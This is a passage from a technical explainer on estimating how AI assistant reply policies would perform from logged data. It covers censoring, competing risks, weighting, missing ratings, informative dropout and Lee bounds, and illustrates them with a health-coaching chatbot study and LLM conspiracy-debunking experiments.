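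The type of reply may affect how many records are lost. Suppose direct answers leave 60% of problems unsolved and clarifying questions leave 55%, but 80% of records remain under follow-up after a direct answer and 95% after a question. The unweighted estimates of unsolved problems are then 48% (0.60 × 0.80) for direct answers and 52% (0.55 × 0.95) for questions, which wrongly makes direct answers look better.

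### Weighting each solution at its own time

With only one kind of event, this framework has no natural place for users who give up. To get the cumulative incidence of solutions, the estimator has to count only solutions by time $t$, and weight each by the chance that the record would last until that solution occurred. Redefine $L$ as the time of the solution or of giving up, whichever comes first. Let $\delta_i$ be 1 if the log shows a solution, 2 if it shows the user giving up, and 0 if the record stops before either. Then

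$$\hat F(\pi_e,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i,a_i)\,\frac{1\{T_i\le t,\ \delta_i=1\}}{\hat G(T_i\mid x_i,a_i)}.$$

A solution at time $s$ appears in the log with probability $G(s \mid x,a)$, so dividing each logged solution's contribution by that probability gives the right total on average. A user who gave up correctly contributes 0, because the assistant can no longer solve the problem. A user whose record stopped also contributes 0, and the larger weights on later solutions compensate for the solutions the log missed.

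A solution's weight should depend on when the problem was solved. Suppose the assistant solves 30 of 100 problems on the first day and 10 users give up. Overnight, a fault cuts off 20 of the 60 remaining records, and on the second day the assistant solves 20 of the 40 problems still being logged. No records had been lost when the first day's problems were solved, so each of those solutions counts once. Each remaining record had a 40/60 chance of staying in the log overnight, so each solution on the second day counts 1.5 times. The estimate is (30 + 20 × 1.5)/100 = 60%. A careless adaptation of IPCW-IPS might give every solution the two-day weight of 1.5, which would yield 75%.

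The hazard-based calculation from the dialysis study also gives 0.30 + 0.60 × 20/40 = 60%. Mao (2026), in *Aalen-Johansen as an augmented IPCW estimator*, proves that the two methods agree in every sample of this kind, as long as the analyst estimates $G$ with the Kaplan-Meier method. They no longer agree if users can pass through an intermediate stage, such as a queue for a human agent, before the problem is solved. In Mao's simulations with such stages, the simple weighted estimate had up to 34% higher variance than the Aalen-Johansen estimate.

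Weighting each solution according to the time it occurs also keeps the estimated curve from falling, because later times only add to the sum. A true cumulative incidence never falls, but *On Estimation and Cross-validation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* warns that the estimated curve can fall if the analyst estimates new weights for a yes-or-no outcome at each time point.

### Allowing the censoring model to be wrong

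Many weighted estimates of cumulative incidence have no outcome model as a backup. Deng and Wang (2025), in *Adjusted Nelson-Aalen estimators by inverse treatment probability weighting*, rely on a single propensity model and assume that records stop completely at random. Risk, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Competing Events with Federated Cumulative Incidence Curves*, also use propensity weights alone. They contribute a way to combine records of 10,281 cancer patients from ten sites without any site sharing data on individuals.

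An analyst could build a doubly robust version by replacing survival with cumulative incidence in IPCW-DR, but it would still need a correct censoring model. To relax that requirement, the outcome model also has to fill in for users whose records stopped. Chen, Rytgaard and colleagues (2023), in *concrete*, give the necessary correction in continuous time. With time divided into periods, it leads to the estimator

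$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid x_i)\,\hat F(t\mid x_i,a) + w(x_i,a_i)\sum_{s\le t}\frac{(1-p_{is})(y_{is}-\hat h^Y_{is}) - p_{is}\,(d_{is}-\hat h^D_{is})}{\hat G(s\mid x_i,a_i)}\right].$$

The sum over $s$ covers the periods in which user $i$ is still waiting and still observed. In each period, $y_{is}$ is 1 if the assistant solves the problem, $d_{is}$ is 1 if the user gives up, and $\hat h^Y_{is}$ and $\hat h^D_{is}$ are the outcome model's predicted hazards for these two events. The term $p_{is}$ is the predicted chance of a solution by time $t$ for a user still waiting after period $s$. The multipliers in the numerator are the amounts by which each event changes that chance. If $p_{is}$ is 0.4, a solution raises it by 0.6 to 1, and giving up lowers it by 0.4 to 0.

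If the outcome model is right, actual and predicted events differ only by chance, so the correction averages to zero whatever the weights are. If the outcome model is wrong but the propensity and censoring models are right, the correction removes the outcome model's error. A wrong censoring model therefore doesn't bias this estimator when the outcome model is right, but it can bias IPCW-DR even then.

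Chen and colleagues' software uses targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which adjusts the predicted hazards until the correction averages zero. The formula allows a random target policy, but the 2023 version of the software handled only fixed rules for a two-way choice made at the start.

Li, Talisa and Chang (2024), in *Doubly Robust Targeted Estimation of Subgroup Average Treatment Effects for Time-to-event Outcomes*, tested a closely related estimator on simulated patients. When the outcome model was wrong, the estimator's error stayed the same, while the error of methods that relied on the outcome model alone tripled. Its error also didn't grow when the treatment model, the censoring model or both were wrong but the outcome model was right. With 3,000 patients, its 95% intervals contained the true effect in 94% to 97% of simulations. None of the five scenarios combined a wrong outcome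 model with a wrong censoring model, and the theory doesn't guarantee accurate estimates in that case. A company with a new kind of log could easily get both models wrong.

Li and colleagues' estimator covers a single treatment decision. *Nonparametric Efficient Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* extends double robustness to rules for repeated decisions, such as when to pause an osteoporosis drug, with fracture as the outcome and death as the competing exit. According to the paper, even a database of millions of patients can shrink drastically as people depart from the rule, drop out, die or have a fracture. This is a particular problem for methods that use weights alone when the outcome is rare.

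### Pseudo-values and several candidate models

Another approach avoids modeling censoring at all. Van Hage, le Cessie and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly robust estimation of marginal cumulative incidence curves for competing risk analysis*, replace each person's partly unknown outcome with a pseudo-value:

$$y_i^*(t) = n\,\hat F(t) - (n-1)\,\hat F^{(-i)}(t),$$

where $\hat F$ is the ordinary Aalen-Johansen estimate and $\hat F^{(-i)}$ is the same estimate without person $i$. With no lost records, the pseudo-value is 1 if the person has had the outcome and 0 otherwise. With lost records, everyone gets a number, and the analyst can use it in a standard doubly robust formula.

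Van Hage and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 4,000 people each, in which about a quarter of the records stopped early. The table gives the bias, in percentage points, in the treated group's cumulative incidence of one outcome.

| Models | Weighting alone | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Treatment model wrong | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
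| Both wrong | 5.8 | 1.8 | −0.9 |

The doubly robust estimate also had the smallest bias here when both models were wrong, but that was partly luck. Its bias in the same group was 1.6 points for the chance of having had neither event, compared with 0.5 for weighting alone. The outcome model alone gave the most precise estimates when it was right.

Van Hage and colleagues' estimator relies on a strict assumption that records are lost independently of when and how the person's follow-up would have ended. They expect the estimator to be sensitive to violations of this assumption but did not test any. The invented support log violates it, because easy conversations were more likely to end in a solution and twice as likely to be lost. Pseudo-values calculated from the whole log would be biased even if the propensity and outcome models were perfect.

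*Multiply-Robust Estimator of Cumulative Incidence Function Difference for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data* (Tian and Wu, 2025) describes a method that lets the analyst supply several candidate models for the treatment and several for the outcome. The method finds weights that satisfy conditions set by all the candidates at once, and only one candidate of either kind needs to be right. Tian and Wu tested it on 500 simulated datasets of 500 people each. With at least one correct model, the 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When every model omitted important variables and misrepresented another variable, the intervals contained it only 8% to 26% of the time.

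Their estimator also uses pseudo-values. In their simulations, records stopped independently of everything else, but the bias with two right and two wrong candidates still grew from about 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points as the share of lost records rose from 10% to 25%. Adding more candidates does not correct for losses that depend on the user, because no candidate describes how records stop.

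## A health-coaching assistant with estimated propensities

The Starbucks test used real customers, but Kubota and colleagues had to simulate how long each one waited before buying something. Melik Ozolcer and Sang Won Bae collected real conversations and ratings for *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, using a web-based health coach they built on the language model Qwen3. Seven students uploaded data from sources such as Apple Health and chatted with the coach over several days. The log has 23 sessions and 350 turns, and the students rated 280 of the replies from one to five stars.

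The coach could search the web, run code to analyze a student's data, or send emails and reminders. Ozolcer and Bae wanted to know how well it would do if it used these tools more or less often. The coach's software hadn't stored the probability of each choice, so they had to estimate these propensities afterwards.

### Reducing a reply to two choices

A language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so a log can't show how well any particular paragraph works. Ozolcer and Bae recorded only which tool each reply used (none, web search, code or email) and whether it was concise or detailed, which gives eight possible actions.

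*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) allows recorded features to replace the full action, provided the action affects the outcome only through those features. The coach's two features don't meet this condition, since a detailed reply based on a web search can cite a sound study or a dubious one. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) warns of large bias when features miss much of an action's effect. Recording many more features reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisy again.

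The problem is smaller if the new policy changes only the tool and the style, and the same language model still writes the text. Dubious studies would then turn up about as often as they did in the log when the same tool and style were chosen in the same context. Ozolcer and Bae have this use in mind. A company that also changed the model or its instructions could not count on the rate staying similar.

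### Fitting the propensities

Ozolcer and Bae fitted one classifier for the tool and another for the style, using features of the conversation and the user, $x_t$. The importance weight for turn $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_e(\text{tool}_t \mid x_t)}{\hat\pi_0(\text{tool}_t \mid x_t)} \times \frac{\pi_e(\text{style}_t \mid x_t)}{\hat\pi_0(\text{style}_t \mid x_t)}.$$

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, in a given context, the coach's choices of tool and style are independent. Suppose it uses a tool in 40% of similar turns and replies concisely in 50%. The product implies that it does both in 20% of turns, so those turns would get a weight of 5 when evaluating a policy that always does both. If only 10% of the replies with tools are concise, the true share is 4% and the weight should be 25.

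The fitted probabilities can also be wrong individually. A model is calibrated if, for example, the coach used a tool in 30% of the turns where the model predicted a 30% chance of tool use. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.157 for the tool and 0.050 for the style. The harm from a gap of 0.157 depends on where in the range of probabilities it occurs, as these invented cases show for a policy that would always use a tool.

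| Fitted propensity | True propensity | Weight used | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.957 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.357 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.207 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 0.02 | 0.177 | 50 | 5.6 |

The weight in the last row is almost nine times too large. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (van der Laan, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures calibration by the ratio of true to fitted propensities instead of the difference. Its method sorts the turns by fitted propensity, merges neighboring turns into groups, and sets each group's weight to the inverse of the choice's observed frequency in that group. If the coach used a tool in 5 of the 50 turns with the lowest fitted propensities, and those turns formed one group, each of the 5 would get a weight of 10, whatever the original model had predicted.

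Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, prove that the usual weighting methods need calibrated propensities to be unbiased. But calibration alone doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate. In the support log from the first example, the assistant asked a clarifying question in half of all conversations. A model that gave every conversation a 50% chance of a question would be perfectly calibrated, yet weighting by its propensities would give a success rate of 49% for asking first instead of 62.5%, because the model doesn't account for how hard the problems were.

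Errors in the propensities grow when weights multiply over many steps. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that, in a simulated 15-step navigation task, an average error of 0.06 in the propensities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%. In real records of sepsis treatment, their neural network was worst calibrated for the sickest patients, who were also the rarest. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that calibrating the weights themselves cut the average error in a policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on a standard set of control tasks.

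Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that propensities estimated from the same log used for scoring often give more accurate results than the true probabilities, because they also correct for chance imbalances. If a coach has a 1/2 probability of using a tool in each of 10 similar turns and uses it in 6, the true weight of 2 counts those 6 turns as 12, while the estimated weight of 10/6 counts them as 10. A company that stores the true probabilities can still fit a model to get this benefit, and can check the model against them.

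### Capping the weights

Ozolcer and Bae capped every weight at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights, or one turn in 350. That low rate is reassuring about extreme weights, but the largest weight in the table above is exactly 50, so the cap would not reduce it.

A cap can also bias the estimate when large weights are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 turns concern injuries, and the coach searched the web in only one of them. That turn should get a weight of 100 when we evaluate a policy of always searching. If the other 900 turns have the right total weight, a cap of 50 shrinks injuries from 10% of the weighted log to 50/950, or about 5%. If web searches work badly for injuries, the policy will look better than it is.

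### Missing ratings

The students left 20% of the replies unrated. Ozolcer and Bae estimated the chance that a student would rate each reply and gave more weight to ratings that were unlikely to exist, much as one does for lost records. With $T$ turns, their estimate of satisfaction is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left[\hat q(x_t,\pi_e) + \frac{m_t}{\hat p_t}\,w_t\left(r_t - \hat q(x_t,a_t)\right)\right],$$

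where $m_t$ is 1 if the student rated the reply, $\hat p_t$ is the estimated chance of a rating, $r_t$ is the rating, and $\hat q$ is an outcome model's prediction of it. The model of missing ratings scored 0.712 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the rated turns did differ from the unrated ones in recorded ways.

This correction fails if students were less likely to rate a reply because they disliked it and nothing else in the record indicated their dislike. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, show how far off an average can be if we assume nothing about the missing ratings. We get the lowest possible average by counting each missing rating as one star and the highest by counting each as five, so with 20% missing the range is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 stars wide. If the coach's observed average was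 about 4.2, its true average could be from 3.6 to 4.4.

Chen and colleagues narrow the range by having a language model read each transcript and judge how satisfied the user was. The judgment can be inaccurate, but among users with the same true rating and recorded traits, it must be unrelated to whether they submitted a rating. In tests based on real customer-service dialogues, this narrowed the ranges by about 89%.

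Most deployed assistants get far fewer ratings than this coach. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, put the usual share below a few percent. At 2%, the range would be 3.92 stars wide, out of a possible 4. They cite a deployment where feedback suggested that 34% of interactions were satisfactory, while the corrected estimate was 83%. In their simulations, the correction was off by 4 to 13 percentage points when they supplied rough response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, and by 22 to 33 points when they didn't.

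### The four policies

Ozolcer and Bae scored tool use separately from satisfaction. A turn scored +1 if a tool succeeded, for example by producing a labeled chart, −1 if it failed, and 0 if no tool was used. They added a small engagement score that rewarded clear replies and penalized slow ones. For these scores, they divided the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of turns, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

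| Policy | Tool outcomes plus engagement | Satisfaction (standardized) | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Follow simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Follow rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

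Always using a tool has the highest combined score but does worse than never using one in both other columns. This can happen because the combined score weights its components differently for different users. For users with low health literacy, the weights are 0.6 for satisfaction, 0.2 for tool outcomes and 0.2 for engagement. For users with high health literacy, they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The first column weights tool outcomes and engagement equally for everyone.

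The never-use policy gets no score from tool outcomes, so its 0.328 comes entirely from engagement. About 81% of tool calls in the log succeeded, which gives a tool score of 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 per turn. If tools succeeded as often under the always-use policy, its engagement score would have to be about −0.39 to give a total of 0.229. For a user with high health literacy, tools and engagement would then contribute roughly 0.5 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.23 to the combined score, against 0.2 × 0.328 = 0.07 without tools. For a user with low health literacy, the contributions would be roughly 0.05 with tools and 0.07 without. The policy's lead comes from the choice to give successful tool calls more weight for users with high health literacy.

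The average also doesn't show the large estimated differences between users. Ozolcer and Bae split users by health literacy and by self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to handle problems).

| Health literacy | Confidence | Tool outcomes plus engagement, always minus never | Satisfaction, always minus never |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
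| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Users with low health literacy and high confidence would be worse off on both measures, and their satisfaction would fall by more than 1.4 standard deviations. These users had given the coach the highest ratings, with a median of 4.5.

Reporting results by group is good practice, but these results support only weak conclusions. With seven users in four groups, at least one group has no more than one person, and the differences have no intervals. The group results are also hard to reconcile with the overall results. For the group results, averaged by share of turns, to match the first table, the low-literacy, high-confidence group would need to supply at least 55% of the turns on one measure and at most 28% on the other. Dividing by the sum of the weights may explain this, since it can change how much each group counts under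 each policy.

The satisfaction column is odd too. In the log, replies averaged 4.38 stars without tools and 4.02 with them. If zero on the standardized scale is the average logged rating, a policy of never using tools should score above zero before any correction, but its estimate is −0.623. Ozolcer and Bae consider their method stable enough to guide changes without new user trials. That seems optimistic, though they acknowledge the small sample and the moderate calibration of the tool model.

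### Turns, conversations and who remains

All these scores describe single turns. At turn 10, the method estimates how well a tool would work after nine replies from the deployed coach, not after nine replies that all used tools. If slow tool calls drove users away, the scores wouldn't show it. A 30-turn conversation also counts six times as much as a 5-turn one.

Scoring whole conversations wasn't feasible with this log. Sessions averaged about 15 turns, and tool use peaked at 70% in turns 5 to 10. Even if the coach had used tools at that rate throughout, only about one session in 200 would have used a tool at every turn, and the log has only 23 sessions.

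Ozolcer and Bae describe performance as declining because ratings averaged 4.36 stars in the first five turns and 4.12 from turn 15 on, but the later average includes only conversations that lasted that long. Kurland, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death*, show how such averages can mislead, using four imaginary people who take a cognitive test. At age 70 they score 90, 84, 84 and 65, an average of about 81. By 75 two have died and the others score 90 and 74, so the average rises to 82 although nobody improved.

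The coach's ratings could have fallen without any user becoming less satisfied. More confident users gave higher ratings (4.3 stars on average against 3.9) and tended to have shorter conversations, so the late turns probably overrepresent people who gave lower ratings from the start. If the two groups contributed equally to the early turns and only less confident users remained later, the average would drop by 0.2 stars, most of the observed 0.24. But differences between users explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings, which suggests that who remained had a smaller effect. Comparing early and late ratings within the conversations that reached turn 15 would help show whether users became less satisfied or the mix of users changed.

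Reply style may affect who remains. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, ran a six-week trial of an exercise coach that switched weekly between three levels of empathy. Of the 33 people who started, 18 didn't finish. Among these dropouts, 50% had their last conversation with the least empathetic version, 33% with the standard version and 17% with the most empathetic. If each version had been equally likely to come last, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The main comparison of the three versions used 13 people, so it provides little evidence about how the people who left would have responded.

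### What the log should contain

Suppose a company wants to estimate how many users would complete a week's exercise plan before abandoning the coach. Its log would need the following fields.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Reply probabilities | The probability of every option at each turn, and the option the user actually received |
| History behind each choice | Everything the software used to choose, including user traits, earlier messages, tool results and the software version |
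| Outcome time | When the user completed the plan, even if that happened outside the chat |
| Exit time and type | When the user left, and whether they gave up, moved to a human coach or lost access |
| End of the record | When and why logging stopped, if the user had neither completed the plan nor left for good |

Even with all these fields, unrecorded user traits could bias the estimate, and we can't use the log to evaluate replies that the deployed coach would never give.

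The Oralytics dental-health trial shows how to store the first two fields. Its software decided twice a day whether to send each of 70 participants a prompt about brushing their teeth. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software saved the probability behind every decision, along with the participant's state, the random seeds and any changes to the code. The software also kept the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Trella and colleagues warn that reconstructing probabilities later can be difficult, because a bug or a phone update may force a code change mid-trial.

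They also found a reason to record what users actually received. At one point the software chose prompts correctly, but another part of the system timed out and sent some participants' phones a blank schedule. An analyst with a log of only the software's choices would have credited the brushing that followed to prompts that never arrived.

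## Conspiracy-theory dialogues and users who leave for unrecorded reasons

Even a company that assigns replies at random and stores the probability of each one may not know why its users leave. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run in July 2024, in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally. American adults wrote what they thought had happened and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The experiment then randomly assigned half of them to chat with a language model instructed to talk them out of conspiracy theories about the shooting, a quarter to debate with the same model whether cats or dogs make better companions, and a quarter to read a list of 15 facts about the shooting. Everyone who finished then rated their belief again.

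Before the second rating, 32 people left the debunking chat, 3 left the chat about pets and nobody left the list. The comparison covered 766 people, so roughly 8% of the debunking group left, compared with under 2% of the pets group. Both chats required at least five exchanges, so the required length doesn't explain the gap. Some people probably left because they disliked being argued with, and they may have been the hardest to persuade.

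Randomization rules out confounding of the reply but doesn't control who drops out. Weights based on recorded facts would barely help, because Costello and colleagues found that the people who left trusted AI slightly more but didn't reliably differ from everyone else in demographics or earlier beliefs.

### Departures with a recorded cause

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested a similar debunking chat on people who had each named a conspiracy theory they believed. Of the 354 people assigned to the chat, 18 left, as did 3 of the 367 who read a single debunking message and 5 of the 208 who chatted about an unrelated topic. The log records a cause for 8 of these 26 people: the software's first call to the language model failed, and they never got a message from the AI.

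If calls fail because a server is overloaded, the failure is unrelated to what the person believes, so people whose calls worked can represent those whose calls failed. Calls might instead fail more often for long messages, and people who write long messages might be harder to persuade. The usual weights for lost records can correct for this if the log includes the length of each message.

The analyst should model the chance that a call works, not the chance that someone stays after a failed call. The dropout rates in *Just the Facts* imply that, in the two chat conditions, all eight people whose first call failed then left, so nobody with a failed call remained to receive extra weight.

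The failed calls explain only some of the departures. Among people whose first call worked, 3.7% left the debunking chat, compared with 0.8% for the single message and 1.0% for the unrelated chat. These 18 departures have no recorded cause.

### Two worlds with the same log

Let $\eta$ be 1 if a user's record lasts until the outcome and 0 if it stops earlier. Let $H$ be the recorded facts, including the reply, and $Y$ the outcome. Dropout is informative if

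$$\Pr(\eta=1 \mid H, Y) \neq \Pr(\eta=1 \mid H).$$

If the two sides are equal, dropout is ignorable, and weights based on recorded facts can correct for it. We can't tell from the log whether they are equal, because $Y$ is missing for exactly the people who left.

Suppose 200 users with identical recorded facts get the same reply. Later, 90 report that they solved their problem, 60 report that they didn't, and 50 have left without reporting either. Two different situations could have produced this log.

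| | Stayed, solved | Stayed, not solved | Left, solved | Left, not solved | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| World B | 90 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 50% |

In World A, leaving is unrelated to the outcome, and the usual estimate of 90/150 = 60% is right. In World B, 90% of the users who solved their problem stayed but only 60% of the others stayed, so the same estimate is 10 points too high. A log of 200,000 users would have the same proportions in both worlds. Without further assumptions, we know only that the success rate is between 45%, if none of the users who left solved their problem, and 70%, if they all did.

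### Weighting by an outcome nobody saw

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for repeated decisions. At step $t$, a person in state $S_t$ gets action $A_t$, which leads to a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. Once a record stops, it never resumes. The goal is to estimate the total reward a policy would earn if no record stopped, with later rewards counting for less.

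Wang and colleagues prove that an ordinary estimator, fitted only to the steps still in the log, approaches the right answer if dropout is ignorable but can be biased if it is informative. The estimator models what follows each action in each state, then averages over a chosen starting population. If many easy problems are lost, it has fewer examples of them, but those examples are still typical. It can therefore approach the right answer when losses depend only on recorded difficulty, whereas simply dropping the lost conversations from the support log gave a wrong success rate under the same condition.

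For informative dropout, Wang and colleagues weight each remaining step by $1/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the probability that the record stops after the action. This probability can depend on $R_{t+1}$ and $S_{t+1}$, which are unobserved for people who left, so the analyst can't fit it like an ordinary propensity. The method therefore needs a shadow variable, $Z$, that is available for everyone, including those who left. $Z$ must help predict the outcome and must be unrelated to leaving among people with the same outcome and the same other recorded facts.

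The analyst then chooses $\lambda$ so that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\eta_{t+1}}{1-\lambda}-1\right)h(S_t,A_t,Z_t)\right]=0,$$

where $h$ is a function of the analyst's choice. If $h$ marks the possible values of $Z$, the weighted number of people who stayed must equal the number who started at each value.

In World B, suppose the company also ran a hidden automatic check on each reply. Half of the replies passed.

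| Hidden check | Stayed, solved | Stayed, not solved | Left | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 63 | 18 | 19 | 100 |
| Failed | 27 | 42 | 31 | 100 |

Let $u$ be the weight for users who stayed and solved their problem, and $v$ the weight for those who stayed and didn't. The weighted counts must add up to 100 in each row:

$$63u + 18v = 100, \qquad 27u + 42v = 100.$$

The solution is $u = 1.11$ and $v = 1.67$, which correspond to staying rates of 90% and 60%. The 90 solved problems then count as 100 out of 200, which gives the true rate of 50%. If the analyst treated the check as just another recorded trait, the estimate would be the average of 63/81 and 27/69, or 58.5%, and most of the bias would remain.

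Even with the hidden check, World A and World B can both fit the same counts. World A fits them if users whose replies failed the check were more likely to leave for some other reason. The 50% estimate depends on assuming that they weren't.

### Simulated dropouts and sepsis patients

Wang and colleagues tested their estimator on simulated records of ten steps each, in which higher rewards made people more likely to leave. When the other variable in the formula for the chance of leaving was zero, that chance was about 10% at each step for a reward of 0 and 17% for a reward of 2. They generated 250 datasets for each setting.

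| Dropout | Estimator | Bias, 500 people | Intervals containing the truth | Bias, 1,000 people | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorable | Unweighted | −0.03 | 97.2% | −0.03 | 94.4% |
| Informative | Unweighted | −0.60 | 90.4% | −0.61 | 82.0% |
| Informative | Weighted | −0.02 | 97.6% | −0.02 | 94.0% |

Doubling the number of people didn't reduce the bias of the unweighted estimate, and it made the 95% intervals less reliable because they narrowed around the wrong value.

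The real data came from intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 72% of the records stopped before the 48-hour window ended, mostly because patients left the unit early. Doctors base discharge partly on a patient's current condition, so Wang and colleagues treated the dropout as informative and used the patient's previous consciousness score as the shadow variable. Weighting raised the estimated value of the doctors' own policy from 2.36 to 2.38 and that of the best learned policy from 5.00 to 5.12, changes well below the standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.6.

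The true values for those patients are unknown, so Wang and colleagues also shortened 4,490 complete records using an invented rule that favored the discharge of alert patients. The doctors' policy had a value of 1.08 in the complete records. Estimates from the shortened records were 0.50 without weights and 0.99 with them. Across four policies, the unweighted estimates were off by 0.57 to 0.72, and the weighted ones by less than 0.1.

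This is encouraging, but the invented rule ignored the previous consciousness score, which made that score a valid shadow variable by design. A real doctor may be quicker to discharge a patient who has been alert all day than one who has just woken up. When a shadow variable's validity is in doubt, Wang and colleagues recommend testing how much the results change with the choice of variable.

### A shadow variable for an assistant

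One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a study of children's mental health in which many teachers' assessments were missing. The parents' reports could serve as the shadow variable, because they predict what the teacher would say but probably don't affect whether the teacher responds.

For an assistant, the closest equivalent may be a second assessment that the user never sees, such as a hidden test of the code it wrote or an automated grader's rating of its answer. Chen and colleagues use a language model to judge satisfaction from transcripts, which relies on the same kind of condition. The condition fails if the grader gives higher scores to long replies and long replies also make users more likely to leave, although the analyst can adjust for length if the log contains it.

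The user's own history is probably a worse choice. Whether the assistant solved someone's last problem may predict whether it solves the next one, but a person it has helped before is also likely to be more patient. Similarly, belief before a debunking chat predicts belief afterwards, but firm believers may leave the chat sooner.

### Lee bounds

Without a credible shadow variable, an analyst can still calculate a range. The economist David Lee proposed a way to do this in a 2009 study of job training and wages.

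Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 users to a direct answer and 1,000 to a clarifying question. After the direct answer, 900 users stay to report the outcome, and 540 of them (60%) solved their problem. After the question, 810 stay, and 567 of them (70%) solved it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but it compares only the users who stay, and these are different sets of people in the two groups.

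Lee's method assumes monotonicity, which here means that everyone who would stay after a question would also stay after a direct answer. Under this assumption, the 810 users who stayed after a question would all have stayed under either reply. Because the company assigned replies at random, about 810 of the users who got a direct answer would also have stayed under either reply. The other 90 or so who stayed after a direct answer would have left if the assistant had asked a question.

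We don't know which 90 they are, so we consider the two extremes. The direct answer's success rate among people who would always stay is 450/810 = 55.6% if all 90 solved their problem and 540/810 = 66.7% if none did. The clarifying question therefore raises the success rate in this group by 3.3 to 14.4 points. For an outcome on a scale, such as belief from 0 to 100, the analyst does the calculation twice, once without the highest tenth of the direct-answer group's values and once without the lowest tenth.

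*Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) explains that people who would remain under either treatment are worth studying because they are the same kind of people in both treatment groups, unlike those who happen to remain. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) notes that we can't directly observe who these people are, so without further assumptions we get only a range for the effect. The larger drawback for a company is that this range doesn't apply to the people the clarifying question drove away.

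Assuming monotonicity can also make the range misleadingly narrow. If both replies kept 90% of users but lost different people, the method would remove nobody and give a single number instead of a range.

### How the debunking results held up

Costello and colleagues calculated Lee bounds for people who believed a conspiracy theory at the start. In the Trump experiment, 24 of 235 believers left the debunking chat, 3 of 131 left the pets chat and none of 96 left the list. To compare the two chats, they removed about 8% of the believers who finished the pets chat. They repeated the experiment with 1,042 believers in September 2025, after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The table shows the effect on people's belief in their own theory, in points.

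| Debunking chat compared with | Difference among finishers | Lee bounds | 95% interval around the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets chat, Trump | −9.1 | −12.0 to −7.5 | −16.6 to −2.8 |
| List of facts, Trump | −4.6 | −9.0 to −1.8 | −13.9 to 3.5 |
| Pets chat, Kirk | −8.0 | −8.2 to −7.4 | −11.7 to −3.8 |
| List of facts, Kirk | −6.2 | −7.6 to −5.6 | −10.9 to −2.3 |

Across all the belief questions in both experiments, 12 comparisons were statistically significant in the main analysis, and the Lee bounds excluded zero for all 12. With sampling error added, the bounds still excluded zero for all seven comparisons from the Kirk experiment and for three of the five from the Trump experiment, though only barely for one of those three. The other two Trump comparisons were with the list.

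In the Kirk comparison, 97.2% of believers finished the debunking chat and 96.5% finished the pets chat. Monotonicity is hard to believe here because it would mean that nobody who left the debunking chat would have finished the one about pets. Without it, we know only that at least 93.7% of people would have finished whichever chat they were given, so we would have to remove up to 3.6% of those who finished the debunking chat and 2.9% of those who finished the pets chat. Before sampling error, that would leave at least about 4.5 points of the 8-point difference on a scale from 0 to 100.

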